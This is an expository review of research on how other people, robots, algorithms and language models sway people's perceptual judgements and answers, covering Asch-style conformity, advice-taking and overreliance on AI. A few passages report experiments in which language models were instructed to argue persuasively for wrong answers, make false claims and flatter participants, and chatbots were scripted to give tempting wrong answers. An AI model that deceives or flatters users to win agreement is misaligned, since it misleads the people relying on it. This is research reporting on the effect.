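On some trials, participants had a rule to go along with the other players or to go against them, and following it affected only the other players' pay. The rule to go along increased the shift in starting point, while the rule to go against reduced it and also lowered the drift rate. The effect on the starting point was stronger when ignoring the rule could cost the other players money, which suggests that participants cared about more than accuracy.

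Toelch and colleagues suggest that their results differ from Germar's because the other people's choices in his studies were right only half the time and so carried no useful information. That explanation seems doubtful, because in their own experiment two arrows that agreed were right only about 57 per cent of the time, and participants received no feedback that would have let them learn this. Participants' assumptions about the other players may have mattered more than the arrows' accuracy.

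Age may also matter. In *Developmental trajectory of social influence integration into perceptual decisions in children*, Large, Pellicano and colleagues (2019) showed children a short video in which one adult or child said a cylinder of dots would spin left or right, and then showed them the cylinder, which appeared to rotate. Children of 12 to 14 tended to follow the advice even when the direction was clear, whether it came from an adult or another child. Younger children showed no consistent tendency to follow it. In the model, the older children's drift rates changed but their starting points did not, while the younger children's starting points moved towards the advice. The advice barely affected autistic children of 12 to 14, who judged the cylinder more accurately after hearing it than non-autistic children of that age did.

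Large and colleagues conclude that what other people tell adolescents may change how they see things, though the researchers want other experiments to confirm this. In monkeys, cells in a visual area of the brain represent which way such a cylinder turns, and the researchers connect the drift rate to similar activity. But they measured only the children's answers and timing, not their brain activity. The drift rate could also change if a child saw the cylinder as before but gave more weight to whatever agreed with the advice. The study didn't compare the advice with a non-social cue, so it can't show that the effect was specifically social.

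### A change that lasted six weeks

A changed judgement that persists after the other person has gone is unlikely to be mere politeness. In *Prolonged visual perceptual changes induced by short-term dyadic training*, Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2024) had people sort dot patterns into those that radiate from the centre and those that circle it. The patterns varied from 0 to 90 degrees, and before training, people switched from one label to the other at about 46 degrees. During 90 minutes of training, 21 participants saw the choices of a supposed partner in the next room, which were produced by a computer that switched labels at 60 degrees.

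By the end, the participants' own dividing line had moved to about 56 degrees. Seventeen of them came back six weeks later, and their line had hardly changed. People who trained alone, or with a partner who switched at 45 degrees, showed no significant shift. Even participants who had practised for several days with accurate feedback shifted by about 5.5 degrees. Another group trained alone and saw answers attributed to an absent adviser. Their shift was about half as large as that of people with a partner supposedly taking part next door. The answers contained the same information, so part of the original effect seems to have come from the partner's supposed presence.

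Zhan and colleagues interpret these results as a genuine change in perception, partly because the model showed changes in drift rate as well as starting point. A simpler explanation is that a pattern at 50 degrees is a mixture, and participants may have learned where their partner drew the line between two words. Similarly, a new shop assistant may learn from colleagues to call a certain size "medium" and keep doing so for years without the clothes looking any bigger or smaller to her. Training also didn't make participants better at telling the patterns apart, which is consistent with a change in labelling.

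Participants in the experiment were more likely to switch to the partner's answer when they had been unsure of their own. They were more confident after switching than after keeping their first answer despite the partner's disagreement. Participants whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy shifted their dividing line further, and the same was true six weeks later.

### Why confidence can't settle the question

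Confidence ratings could show whether a group has changed what someone sees if people who only go along with the group stay privately unsure, while those who really see what it reports feel sure. Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption, without any social pressure, in *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience*. Participants saw a line and then either judged whether it was longer or shorter than a reference line and rated their confidence, or adjusted another line until it matched the length they had seen. They didn't know in advance which task they would get.

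The researchers biased people's answers in three ways. Some participants saw the Müller–Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is. Others either knew that one answer was correct three times as often as the other, or lost five times as many points for one kind of mistake as for the other. All three methods shifted people's answers and confidence, but only the illusion changed the length of the line they drew.

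In the first experiment, the penalties moved the point at which people switched from "short" to "long" by roughly 20 pixels, on a line about 400 pixels long, but they reproduced the line's length almost exactly as before. So people can change their answer, and feel more or less sure of it, while the line looks the same to them. If a penalty can have this effect, disagreement from a group probably can too.

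The matching task is a better test than confidence or the drift rate, although it still relies on memory and honest reporting. None of the conformity experiments described here used it. An experimenter could have a participant hear seven people misjudge the length of a line, then ask the participant to draw that length in private. A drawing that shifted towards the group's answer would be much stronger evidence of a change in perception than Asch's interviews provided. There is strong evidence that other people change what someone decides, but the evidence that they change what someone sees is suggestive at best.

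### Advisers who only look trustworthy

People often judge within moments whether a stranger looks trustworthy, and earlier studies found that they follow advice about preferences or money more readily when it comes from a stranger who does. Van der Biest, Verschooren and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual judgments are resistant to the advisor's perceived level of trustworthiness*, tested whether this is also true of judgments about what people see. They used deep-fake software to animate computer-generated faces designed to look trustworthy or untrustworthy. While 199 participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, one of the faces said "left" or "right".

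On difficult trials where the advice was correct, participants agreed with trustworthy-looking advisers 78.3 per cent of the time and with untrustworthy-looking ones 79.2 per cent. The advisers' appearance made no meaningful difference to participants' speed or confidence either. The advice itself did affect their answers. On equally difficult trials, they were right 79 per cent of the time when the advice was correct and 61 per cent when it was wrong.

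The faces may not have differed enough to matter. An earlier group of 100 people had rated faces made in the same way, and the trustworthy ones scored only slightly higher. Van der Biest and colleagues didn't have anyone rate the particular faces in the main experiment. Participants also had good reason to disregard appearances, because both kinds of adviser were always right on the easy trials, where participants could check the advice against what they saw. The experiment did not test trust based on a long record of good judgement, such as a friend's.

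## Experiments in which a machine contradicts what someone sees

A person who contradicts a roomful of strangers may worry about looking foolish or rude. She has less reason to worry about offending a machine, so replacing Asch's actors with machines might show how often people yield only because they take the other answers as evidence. Using machines doesn't remove social pressure entirely, though, because people can be polite even to computers. Clifford Nass and his colleagues found that users rated a computer more favourably when they filled in the evaluation on that computer than on a different one. Nass and Byron Reeves concluded that people automatically treat computers as social beings. If they are right, a group of robots should sway people much as a group of students does.

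### Robots in Asch's line task

In *A peer pressure experiment*, Brandstetter and colleagues (2014) replaced the actors with four small humanoid Nao robots. They dressed each robot differently and gave it a recorded human voice. Participants yielded to human companions but not to the robots, whether the lines were easy or hard to tell apart.

In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) found the same difference among 60 adults, who judged Asch's lines either alone, with three human actors, or with three Nao robots. Each robot was 58 centimetres tall, had its own name, voice and eye colour, and sometimes turned to look at the participant after answering. When the human actors gave wrong answers, participants made many more mistakes than people judging alone, and 83 per cent of those mistakes matched the actors' answer. The robots had no detectable effect, though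 with only 20 adults in each group, the experiment could have missed a small one.

Vollmer and colleagues then tested 43 children aged seven to nine, either alone or with the robots. The children with robots did worse than the others, but only on the trials where the robots were wrong. About 74 per cent of their mistakes on those trials matched the robots' answer, compared with the 50 per cent expected if they had chosen between the two wrong lines at random. The researchers did not test children with human companions, so we can't tell whether children yield more to robots or to other children.

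Vollmer suggested to Bower, a reporter for Science News, that children may see a robot as "a social character". The children may also have been deferring to the adult who introduced the robots and treated them as fellow participants. Or children and adults may have understood the task differently. The researchers told adults that they were studying visual discrimination in humans and robots, which gave the adults a reason to suspect that the robots' eyesight was being tested too. They told the children that it was an "eye test", so the children may have assumed that only their own eyes were being tested.

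Adults do sometimes go along with robots. In another experiment, people played a game that had no objectively correct answers with three small robots, and often changed their answers to match the group's. Uncertainty about the answer may not fully explain this, because Brandstetter's participants ignored the robots even when the lines were hard to tell apart. It may matter more whether people expect a robot to be good at the task. Vollmer and colleagues didn't ask participants how well they thought the robots could see, so their results don't show whether adults felt no social pressure from the robots or thought the robots were poor judges of lines.

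It is also unclear whether several machines sway people more than one does. Kitadai and Nakamoto (2026), in *The Conformity Effects of AI-Generated Advice on Individual Choice*, registered a plan to test this with 240 people in a laboratory and more online. Participants would count objects, such as apples, in four pictures that AI systems tend to get wrong. They would then receive advice from one person, several people, one AI system or several AI systems.

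### Less sure before the machine has answered

Other researchers have used a single adviser and a harder task, on which a sensible participant might well want help. Sanchez, Tomei and colleagues (2024), in *What the eyes, confidence, and partner's identity can tell*, showed participants two clouds of moving dots and asked which cloud's direction was closer to vertical. Participants chose a cloud, reported whether they were sure, saw a partner's choice and then kept or changed their own. In some blocks of trials the partner was supposedly another person, and in others a machine-learning program. The researchers had scripted both partners to be equally accurate.

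| | Machine partner | Human partner |
|---|---|---|
| First answers rated "sure" | 59% | 63% |
| Disagreements in which participants switched | 54% | 35% |
| Final answers right | 87% | 82% |

Participants rated their confidence before they saw the partner's choice, so the machine hadn't yet contradicted them on that trial. They knew only which kind of partner would answer next. Their first answers were about as accurate with either partner, so they probably didn't stop paying attention when a machine was there to help. Perhaps people are less willing to say they are sure when they expect the next answer to come from a better judge.

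This is weak evidence, because Sanchez and colleagues analysed only 14 people and the difference in confidence was just four percentage points. They recruited 21, but six couldn't finish because of technical problems or trouble keeping their eyes still, and the researchers excluded one who claimed to be sure every time. They warn that the direction of the effect may depend on the setting, since other studies have found that people mistrust machines. The difference in switching was much larger. Lower confidence seems to explain little of it, because the partner's identity affected switching even after the analysis accounted for confidence.

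Much of the switching was sensible. The partners were right on 80 per cent of hard trials, 90 per cent of intermediate ones and all the easy ones, or 90 per cent overall, whereas participants' first answers were right only 76 per cent of the time. Participants would have scored higher with either partner if they had always adopted the partner's answer. On the whole, they relied too little on both partners, especially the human one.

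Participants used their own confidence to decide when to switch. They switched about 49 percentage points more often when they were unsure than when they were sure, but only about 16 points more often when they were wrong than when they were right. We would expect this difference, because people can act on their doubts but can't directly see whether they are mistaken.

Their confidence was only a rough guide to whether they were right, however. The averages that Sanchez and colleagues report imply that participants were right about 83 per cent of the time when they felt sure and 64 per cent when they didn't, both below the partner's average of 90 per cent. Under Maya's switching rule, someone who knew these averages would usually have taken the partner's answer even when she felt sure. The participants didn't know the averages, because they hadn't worked with either partner before and the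 researchers had told them that the machine, like a person, could make mistakes.

### The confidence people see in machines

People may defer to a machine partly because they think it is more confident in its answer. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments, each with 52 to 113 people, on how confident people think humans and machines are. In most of them, participants watched a supposed person and a supposed machine make a series of choices, and rated how confident each seemed from 0 to 100. In the first three, the choice was which of two patches of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern. The researchers generated both sets of choices in the same way, so the supposed person and machine were equally accurate and quick.

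| Task and description | Machine's apparent confidence | Person's apparent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the pattern: a "robot", with human-like timing | 54 | 46 |
| Finding the pattern: a "robot", with fast, regular timing | 64 | 52 |
| Finding the pattern: a "computer algorithm", with fast, regular timing | 57 | 48 |
| Choosing the country with the larger or smaller population | 63 | 59 |
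| Naming the emotion on a face | 70 | 70 |

Participants rated both agents as more confident after quick answers and after correct answers to easy questions, but their ratings started higher for the machine. In the first experiment, this gap narrowed as people watched more choices but never disappeared.

These ratings are hard to interpret. A program that picks one of two patches may have nothing that corresponds to feeling sure, so a participant who rates its confidence at 64 may only mean that she thinks it is probably right.

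In the fifth experiment, 52 people looked for the pattern themselves, saw the choice of another person or a computer algorithm, and could then change their answer. The adviser disagreed with them on 36 per cent of trials, and they reversed their choice in about 30 per cent of those disagreements. They reversed more often when their first choice had been wrong, which shows that they had some sense of when they needed help. They also reversed more often when the adviser was supposedly an algorithm. In Colombatto and Fleming's statistical model, a wrong first choice multiplied the odds of a reversal by about 2.7 and the algorithm label by about 3.9, so the label had at least as much influence as whether the person needed correcting.

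Unlike Sanchez's partners, these advisers were about as accurate as the participants. Always switching would therefore have given about the same score as never switching, so we can't call a reversal rate of 30 per cent too high or too low. Participants could gain from the advice only by switching when they were less sure than usual, and they couldn't identify those occasions from the adviser's label.

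The experiment also doesn't show that people took the algorithm's advice because they thought the algorithm was more confident, since participants didn't rate their own confidence or the adviser's. People may have thought that algorithms are more accurate, which could explain both the high confidence ratings in the other experiments and the reversals in this one.

### Learning a machine's bias

Switching an answer to match advice affects only that answer. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied whether repeated contradiction also changes the answers people give before they see any advice. They showed participants each set of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad.

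The researchers first made a biased program. Fifty people each judged 100 sets and called 53 per cent of them "more sad", a slight bias. The researchers then trained a neural network, a program that adjusts itself to match examples, on those 5,000 answers. The network classified 65 per cent of new sets as "more sad".

The program exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. People were right only 63 per cent of the time, and when examples are that unreliable, a program can match more of them by giving the more common answer more often. Glickman and Sharot checked this by training the same kind of program on correct answers with a 3-point bias added, and it reproduced that bias. When they trained it on random answers with the same bias, it classified every set as "more sad".

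Fifty new people judged 150 sets alone, then 300 with the program. On each of the 300, they gave their own answer, saw the program's and could change theirs. They switched in 32.7 per cent of the cases where the program disagreed with them. People working without a partner changed their answers on only about 4 per cent of trials.

Participants' first answers shifted as well. They called 49.9 per cent of sets "more sad" when judging alone and 61.4 per cent in the last block with the program, most of the way to the program's own rate of 65 per cent. They gave each first answer before seeing the program's output for that set, so they couldn't have been copying it.

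Three more groups of 50 did the same task. One group saw other people's answers. Another saw the program's answers but thought they came from a person, and the last saw people's answers but thought they came from a program.

| Real source of the answers | What participants were told | Switched when contradicted | First answers "more sad", first block to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Program | 32.7% | 50.7% to 61.4% |
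| Program | Person | 16.8% | 50.5% to 55.3% |
| People | Program | 31.8% | 49.0% to 54.6% |
| People | Person | 11.3% | No significant change |

### When the machine is right

Participants can also learn something useful from a machine. In another experiment by Glickman and Sharot, 120 people estimated what percentage of 100 moving dots were heading right. They did 30 trials alone and then 30 with each of three algorithms. One algorithm always gave the correct figure. The second was about 25 points too high on average. The third was just as far off on average, but its errors were random and went in both directions.

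After each estimate, participants decided how much weight to give the algorithm's answer before seeing it. Their own estimates were off by an average of 15.0 points when they worked alone and 13.5 with the accurate algorithm. With the biased one, they overestimated by 2.7 points, up from 0.6 alone. They picked up only a small part of its 25-point bias in 30 trials. Both effects were larger in longer experiments where each person used only one algorithm. People overestimated by 5.0 points with the biased algorithm and reduced their average error by about 3.6 points with the accurate one.

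Participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one had, but the two had about the same influence when measured against participants' starting point. People who pick up a tool's bias may therefore not realise it, which makes the bias hard to correct.

People can pick up a bias from a machine even when they make no judgement for it to contradict. Glickman and Sharot showed participants pictures of financial managers made by Stable Diffusion, a program that turns written descriptions into images. White men appeared in 85 per cent of the pictures. Asked which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager, participants chose a white man 32 per cent of the time before seeing the pictures and 38 per cent afterwards. A group who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such increase.

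### Whether the faces looked sadder

Participants in the main experiment may have learned only which answer to give when in doubt, without the faces themselves coming to look sadder to them. If a trusted program classifies 65 per cent of sets as "more sad", a participant could reasonably conclude that sad sets are more common and guess "sad" whenever she can't tell. Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues found that people who knew one answer was more common changed their answers about a line without drawing it any differently. Glickman and Sharot had no comparable test for faces, such as asking participants to adjust a single face until it matched the average they had seen.

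We also don't know how long the change lasts. Glickman and Sharot didn't retest their participants, and they list this as an open question. Zhan and colleagues found that a supposed human partner could shift people's judgements of dot patterns for at least six weeks. But if Glickman and Sharot's participants had only been guessing "sad" when in doubt, accurate feedback might well undo the habit quickly.

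### Believed to be better, or easier to learn from

Glickman and Sharot discuss two explanations for why the program changed people's judgements more than other people did. Participants may have believed the program was more accurate. Or its answers may have been easier to learn from, because a trained program is less erratic than a person, so any bias it has shows more clearly.

The false labels help to show that, when people decided whether to give way on a particular set of faces, their beliefs about the source mattered far more than the answers it gave. On average, telling participants that the answers came from a program raised their rate of switching by about 18 percentage points, whoever had really produced the answers. Using the program's real answers raised it by only about 3 points.

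People's first answers gradually shifted towards the program's bias, even when they thought they were seeing another person's answers. People who saw human answers labelled as a program's also became more biased. The shift was largest when the answers both came from a program and had that label, so both the source of the answers and the label seem to affect what people learn.

The program was more consistent than the human partners, but it was also more biased, classifying 65 per cent of sets as "more sad" compared with their 55 per cent. Participants may therefore have learned more from it because there was more bias to learn, rather than because it was consistent. To test consistency alone, researchers would need two partners with the same bias and the same label, one consistent and one inconsistent.

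The dot experiment comes closer. Neither the accurate algorithm nor the noisy one was biased, but participants' own estimates improved more with the accurate one. Participants knew that both were algorithms, so the label can't explain the difference. However, the accurate algorithm was always right as well as consistent, and participants may have come to trust it more because it was right.

Colombatto and Fleming's last experiment directly supports the idea that people rate a machine as more confident because they believe it is accurate. Participants watched two algorithms, one right 79 per cent of the time and the other 54 per cent, and saw after each choice whether it was correct. Both algorithms were then right 65 per cent of the time, and participants no longer got feedback. They still rated the algorithm that had done better earlier as more confident, at 59 compared with 55. A general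 preference for machines can't explain this difference, since both were algorithms.

The experimenters' descriptions may have partly shaped what people believed in these experiments. Glickman and Sharot described the program as an algorithm "trained to perform the task" and the human partner as another participant who had already done it. Colombatto and Fleming's descriptions for the advice experiment differed in much the same way. A reasonable person would expect more from a trained specialist than from a random stranger, whether or not the specialist is a machine. Neither study included a human partner described as trained, so we can't tell how much of the effect comes from the word "algorithm" and how much from "trained".

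The two studies also seem to conflict over emotions. Colombatto and Fleming found no overall difference in how confident people thought machines and humans were when naming the emotion on a face, and suggest that people doubt a machine's ability to recognise feelings. But Glickman and Sharot's participants also judged emotions, and they switched about twice as often or more when they thought the answers came from a program. One possible reason is that their task, averaging 12 faces in half a second, seems more like rapid calculation than like understanding someone's feelings, and people may expect a computer to be good at calculation. The studies also measured different things, and a person can think two advisers are equally confident but still prefer one's advice.

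Expectations about accuracy would also explain why adults ignored the Nao robots but followed unseen programs. An adult who can see which line matches has little to gain from a second opinion, and nothing about a knee-high robot suggests that it judges lines better than a person does. Nobody has shown this directly, because the robot and algorithm studies differ in almost every other respect, including the task, the number of advisers and whether people answered aloud.

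Whether participants were right to prefer the machine depends on the experiment. In the dot task by Sanchez and colleagues, participants should have trusted both the machine and the supposed human more than they did. In the face task, the program was right only 66 per cent of the time, barely more than the people it had learned from. Its accuracy and bias together imply that it was right in about 73 per cent of the cases it classified as "more happy", but only 62 per cent of those it classified as "more sad". A participant who had worked this out would have given more weight to "more happy", the program's rarer answer. Instead, participants themselves answered "more sad" more often as the trials went on.

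## Experiments in which a language model contradicts someone's answer

The robots and programs that contradicted people about lines, dots and faces gave only an answer. A language model can also give reasons, reply to objections and flatter the person who disagrees with it. In three recent sets of experiments, people often followed such a model when it was wrong, and resisted it less than older research suggested they would.

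### Giving advice too little weight

In a study published in 2000, Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger asked people to guess the years of historical events, showed them another person's guess and let them revise their own. People gave their own guesses more weight than was best for accuracy, which psychologists call *egocentric discounting*. People typically move about a third of the way towards an adviser's answer, so someone who guesses 1800 and hears 1830 will settle on about 1810. One likely reason is that people know why they made their own guess but not why the adviser made a different one.

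Berkeley Dietvorst and his colleagues reported in 2015 that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, and called this *algorithm aversion*. But in 2019 Jennifer Logg and her colleagues reported that people often gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm, and called this *algorithm appreciation*. The two findings are compatible if people have high expectations of algorithms and are disappointed when they see one fail.

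Discounting advice should make people slow to switch between two answers. Suppose someone is 80 per cent sure of A, and an adviser is certain of B. If she moves a third of the way towards the adviser, she'll still be 53 per cent sure of A, so she'll keep her answer.

### A chatbot that gives the tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants worked alone, while others could choose to consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to about half the questions and the tempting wrong one to the rest, each time with a short explanation. The three experiments included 1,372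 people.

In the first experiment, 359 people attempted puzzles in a laboratory, some alone and some with a chatbot available. Those with the chatbot consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed its advice 92.7 per cent of the time when it was right and 79.8 per cent when it was wrong. People working alone got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. People with the chatbot available got 71.0 per cent right when it was correct and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong.

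Shaw and Nave didn't record a first answer, so the figure of 79.8 per cent doesn't measure how often people switched answers. The chatbot's mistakes were ones people tend to make by themselves, so someone who would have said "10 cents" anyway counts as having followed it.

The accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of how often the advice did harm. Accuracy was 14.3 percentage points lower when the chatbot was wrong than when people worked alone, but they consulted it on only 53 per cent of the puzzles where it was wrong. If it made no difference when they didn't consult it, wrong advice led them to miss an answer they would have got right alone in about 27 of every 100 consultations, or about a third of the times they followed it.

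Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting a machine's answer with little or no scrutiny. But they infer the lack of scrutiny from the answers people gave, so someone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing would count as having surrendered, just like someone who copied the answer without reading it.

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They got fewer puzzles right than participants without a time limit, but when they consulted the chatbot, they followed its wrong answers about as often (72.3 per cent of the time, compared with 74.6 per cent).

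The third experiment had 450 participants. Some earned 20 cents and a chance to win $20 for each correct answer, and learned straight away whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent for those who got neither money nor feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2 per cent compared with 87.6), so they hadn't just become more suspicious of it. They did much better on a puzzle without the chatbot too, which suggests they were thinking harder and could catch more of its mistakes. Because the money and the feedback came together, we can't tell which helped.

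### Fewer people say "I don't know"

People who doubt both their own answer and the machine's can decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still decline when a language model offers them an answer. They asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that people rarely write about online, and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that answered these questions wrongly almost every time. More advanced models often answered them correctly.

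Each participant got six questions and could decline to answer any of them. In the last three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live model, on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: recorded wrong answers, on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
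| 2: on request, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2: on request, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3: on request, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3: on request, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4: shown automatically, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4: shown automatically, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI advice answered more questions but got fewer right. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that some of them must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out.

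The second experiment also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Without AI or payment, participants' average confidence was 29.6 and they got 28 per cent of the questions right, so on average they judged their own accuracy well. With AI, their confidence rose to 75.9 and their accuracy fell to 10 per cent. The gap was almost as large when participants with AI were paid, with an average confidence of 73.5 and 17 per cent of answers right.

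Advice can also raise confidence when it is incomplete rather than false. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, people planned events such as a camping trip. People randomly assigned to see an AI system's plan became more confident in both themselves and the system. The researchers had removed an important step from each plan, and people who relied on the plans often failed to notice.

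Money made the film participants more careful. In the third experiment, they asked for advice on 4.53 of the six questions when money was at stake, compared with 5.27 when it wasn't. In the fourth, where they couldn't avoid seeing the advice, they got twice as many questions right with money at stake. But they still did badly. At the rates in the fourth experiment, a paid participant would lose about 39 cents over six questions with AI advice and about 4 cents without it.

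Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and nobody told them which answers were right. Under the payment rule, answering is better than declining whenever the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. Someone who expected the model to be right 70 per cent of the time was therefore right to stop saying "I don't know", though wrong to expect that accuracy on questions like these. The experiments had no condition in which the advice was usually right, so they can't show whether people would decline less often only when they have some reason to trust the answer.

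### An adviser with a record

People who use the same assistant every day can learn how reliable it is. Jones and colleagues studied this in four experiments by giving each participant one adviser for five conversations. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability. One was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. The questions were so misleading that people did no better than chance.

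Participants then discussed five of the questions with the adviser, a language model. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The researchers had instructed the model to be as persuasive as it could and allowed it to make false claims. Participants knew only that the adviser might not always be correct.

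The table shows how often participants adopted the language model's answer in the fifth conversation. That answer was always wrong in the third experiment and was right for about half the participants in the others.

| Experiment | Participant's first answer to the fifth question | Told the right answers? | Adviser always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
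| 1 (123 people) | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 people) | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 people) | Sure and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 (97 people) | Sure and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 (140 people) | Sure, correct or not | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

The third experiment had 420 participants, but about half of them saw a short message instead of having a conversation. It is the best test of feedback because it randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. Without feedback, people followed the adviser 38 or 48 per cent of the time depending on its record, a difference that could easily be chance.

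When given feedback, most participants responded reasonably to the adviser's record. For example, a participant might be very sure of her first answers to four questions, then learn that two were wrong and that the adviser was right on all four. A simple way to estimate a success rate from so few cases is to add one success and one failure to the record. This gives about 83 per cent for the adviser and 50 per cent for her own confident answers. By the switching rule, she should take the adviser's answer to the fifth question, even if she feels 95 per cent sure of hers. The 67 per cent of participants who did so were wrong only because the researchers had arranged for a reliable adviser to fail at that point. For an adviser that had been wrong all four times, the estimate is about 17 per cent, and 79 per cent of participants rightly kept their own answer.

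### Why people learned so little without feedback

Participants who received no feedback noticed some false claims. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the model disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81 per cent of the time if it was right and 48 per cent if it was wrong. But those who had resisted a false claim were no more cautious in the fifth conversation, perhaps because nobody had confirmed that they were right to resist.

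Yaniv and Kleinberger's participants did learn, without feedback, how good an adviser was. Jones and colleagues explain that a guess at a date can reveal ignorance that a choice between two answers can't. Anyone who hears that the United States adopted its constitution in 1450 knows that the speaker is a poor guide. A language model can also add an explanation that makes an implausible answer sound sensible.

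The researchers also chose questions so that participants had been confidently right about half of the first four and confidently wrong about the other half. This removed another clue, because in ordinary life people are usually right about the things they are surest of. That is how Maya could tell that her program might be faulty when it missed a man's glasses. Participants in these experiments couldn't learn much by checking the model against the answers they were sure of, so the results may exaggerate how helpless people are without feedback.

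Feedback lowered people's trust in bad advisers more than it raised their trust in good ones. In the fourth experiment, participants who disagreed with the language model deferred to it 83 per cent of the time even in the first conversation. This fits earlier work on algorithms, in which people started with high expectations and lost them after seeing mistakes.

### What conversation adds

In the third experiment, some participants saw only the message "The correct answer is", followed by an answer, from what the researchers called an experimental AI assistant. Among participants who had been sure of their own, correct answer to the fifth question, 17 per cent of those who saw only this message adopted the wrong answer, compared with 42 per cent of those who had a conversation. So people may discount a bare opinion from a machine, much as they discount one from a person, and give way more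 often when the machine's answer comes with arguments.

The model's arguments did not always lead people to the right answer. Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that people who were 90 per cent sure of their first answer were about 17 percentage points more likely to give way when the model was right than when it was wrong. For people who were 50 per cent sure on the researchers' scale, the estimated difference was only about one point, perhaps because they knew too little about the question to check the model's argument.

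The researchers also examined which tactics were associated with success. A model that flattered the participant in its first message was more likely to win the argument, even after the researchers controlled for what the participant had already said. They did not assign flattery at random, so something else about those conversations may explain the result.

### Language models compared with human advisers

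In the fourth experiment, some participants talked to another participant instead of a language model. The human and model advisers had the same instructions to persuade. Participants ended up with the adviser's answer 83 per cent of the time when the adviser was a language model and 65 per cent when it was a human. These figures cover all five conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with the participant from the start.

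A good record also made more difference for the language model than for human advisers. In the fifth conversation, participants gave way 90 per cent of the time to a model that had always been right, and 55 per cent of the time to one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 per cent, too close to show a real difference.

This seems to have had more to do with what the advisers wrote than with what people thought of machines. Nobody told participants whether their adviser was a person or a model. Nearly all those who talked to the model recognised it as an AI system. About half of those who talked to a person also thought they were talking to an AI system, and they gave way about as often as those who guessed correctly. But in the face experiment by Glickman and Sharot, the label "program" made people switch much more often. Those participants saw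 only an answer, so they had little except the label to judge it by.

The human advisers also had no special knowledge of the subject, and the researchers asked them to argue against their own first answer about half the time. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the model's. Even when assigned to defend the correct answer, they made false statements in 35 per cent of conversations, compared with about 5 per cent for the model. One wrote that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". A participant might reasonably doubt someone who gave the right answer for such a bad reason. The experiment shows that people follow a fluent model more than a random stranger, but they might well trust a physics teacher as much as the model.

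### Rating an adviser as unreliable and still following it

In the first experiment, participants whose adviser had been wrong in all four earlier conversations rated their likelihood of following its advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7, but 61 per cent of them had just adopted its answer to the fifth question.

This is less inconsistent than it looks. Participants gave their ratings after learning the right answer to the fifth question, so some had discovered yet another mistake by then. Participants had also been very unsure of their own answer to that question, and Jones and colleagues calculate that people with so little confidence would have switched about 40 per cent of the time by chance. Someone can also think an adviser is generally poor but find a particular argument convincing.

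The second experiment is harder to explain this way, because participants never learned the right answers. They rated the adviser that was always wrong as making more mistakes than the one that was always right, with scores of 4.0 and 3.0 out of 7. But they followed both about 90 per cent of the time on the fifth question. They may have had a suspicion too weak to change their decision.

Participants were also poor at telling why an adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, those with the worst adviser thought that honest errors and instructions to mislead them were almost equally likely explanations. This matters because a model that makes honest errors may still be reliable on other subjects, but one instructed to mislead could be most dangerous when it seems most convincing.

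### Several advisers, and accusations of lying

Someone who doubts one chatbot can ask others. *More Isn't Always Better*, which tested panels of AI advisers, found that a small panel helped people more than a single adviser did, but larger panels did not help more than small ones. People relied too much on panels that agreed, and a single dissenter reduced this overreliance, just as an ally reduced conformity in Asch's experiments. When the advisers disagreed widely, people struggled to decide which to follow. Some deference to a unanimous panel is reasonable, though language models often make the same mistakes.

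People can also rely too little on a machine's judgement. In a 2021 study by Bennett Kleinberg and Bruno Verschuere, an ordinary text classifier, which couldn't argue for its verdicts, judged whether people's written statements about their plans were true. The classifier alone was right 69 per cent of the time. When people saw its verdicts and could overrule them, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. Kleinberg and Verschuere suggest that people tend to assume others are telling the truth, so they reject too many accusations of lying.

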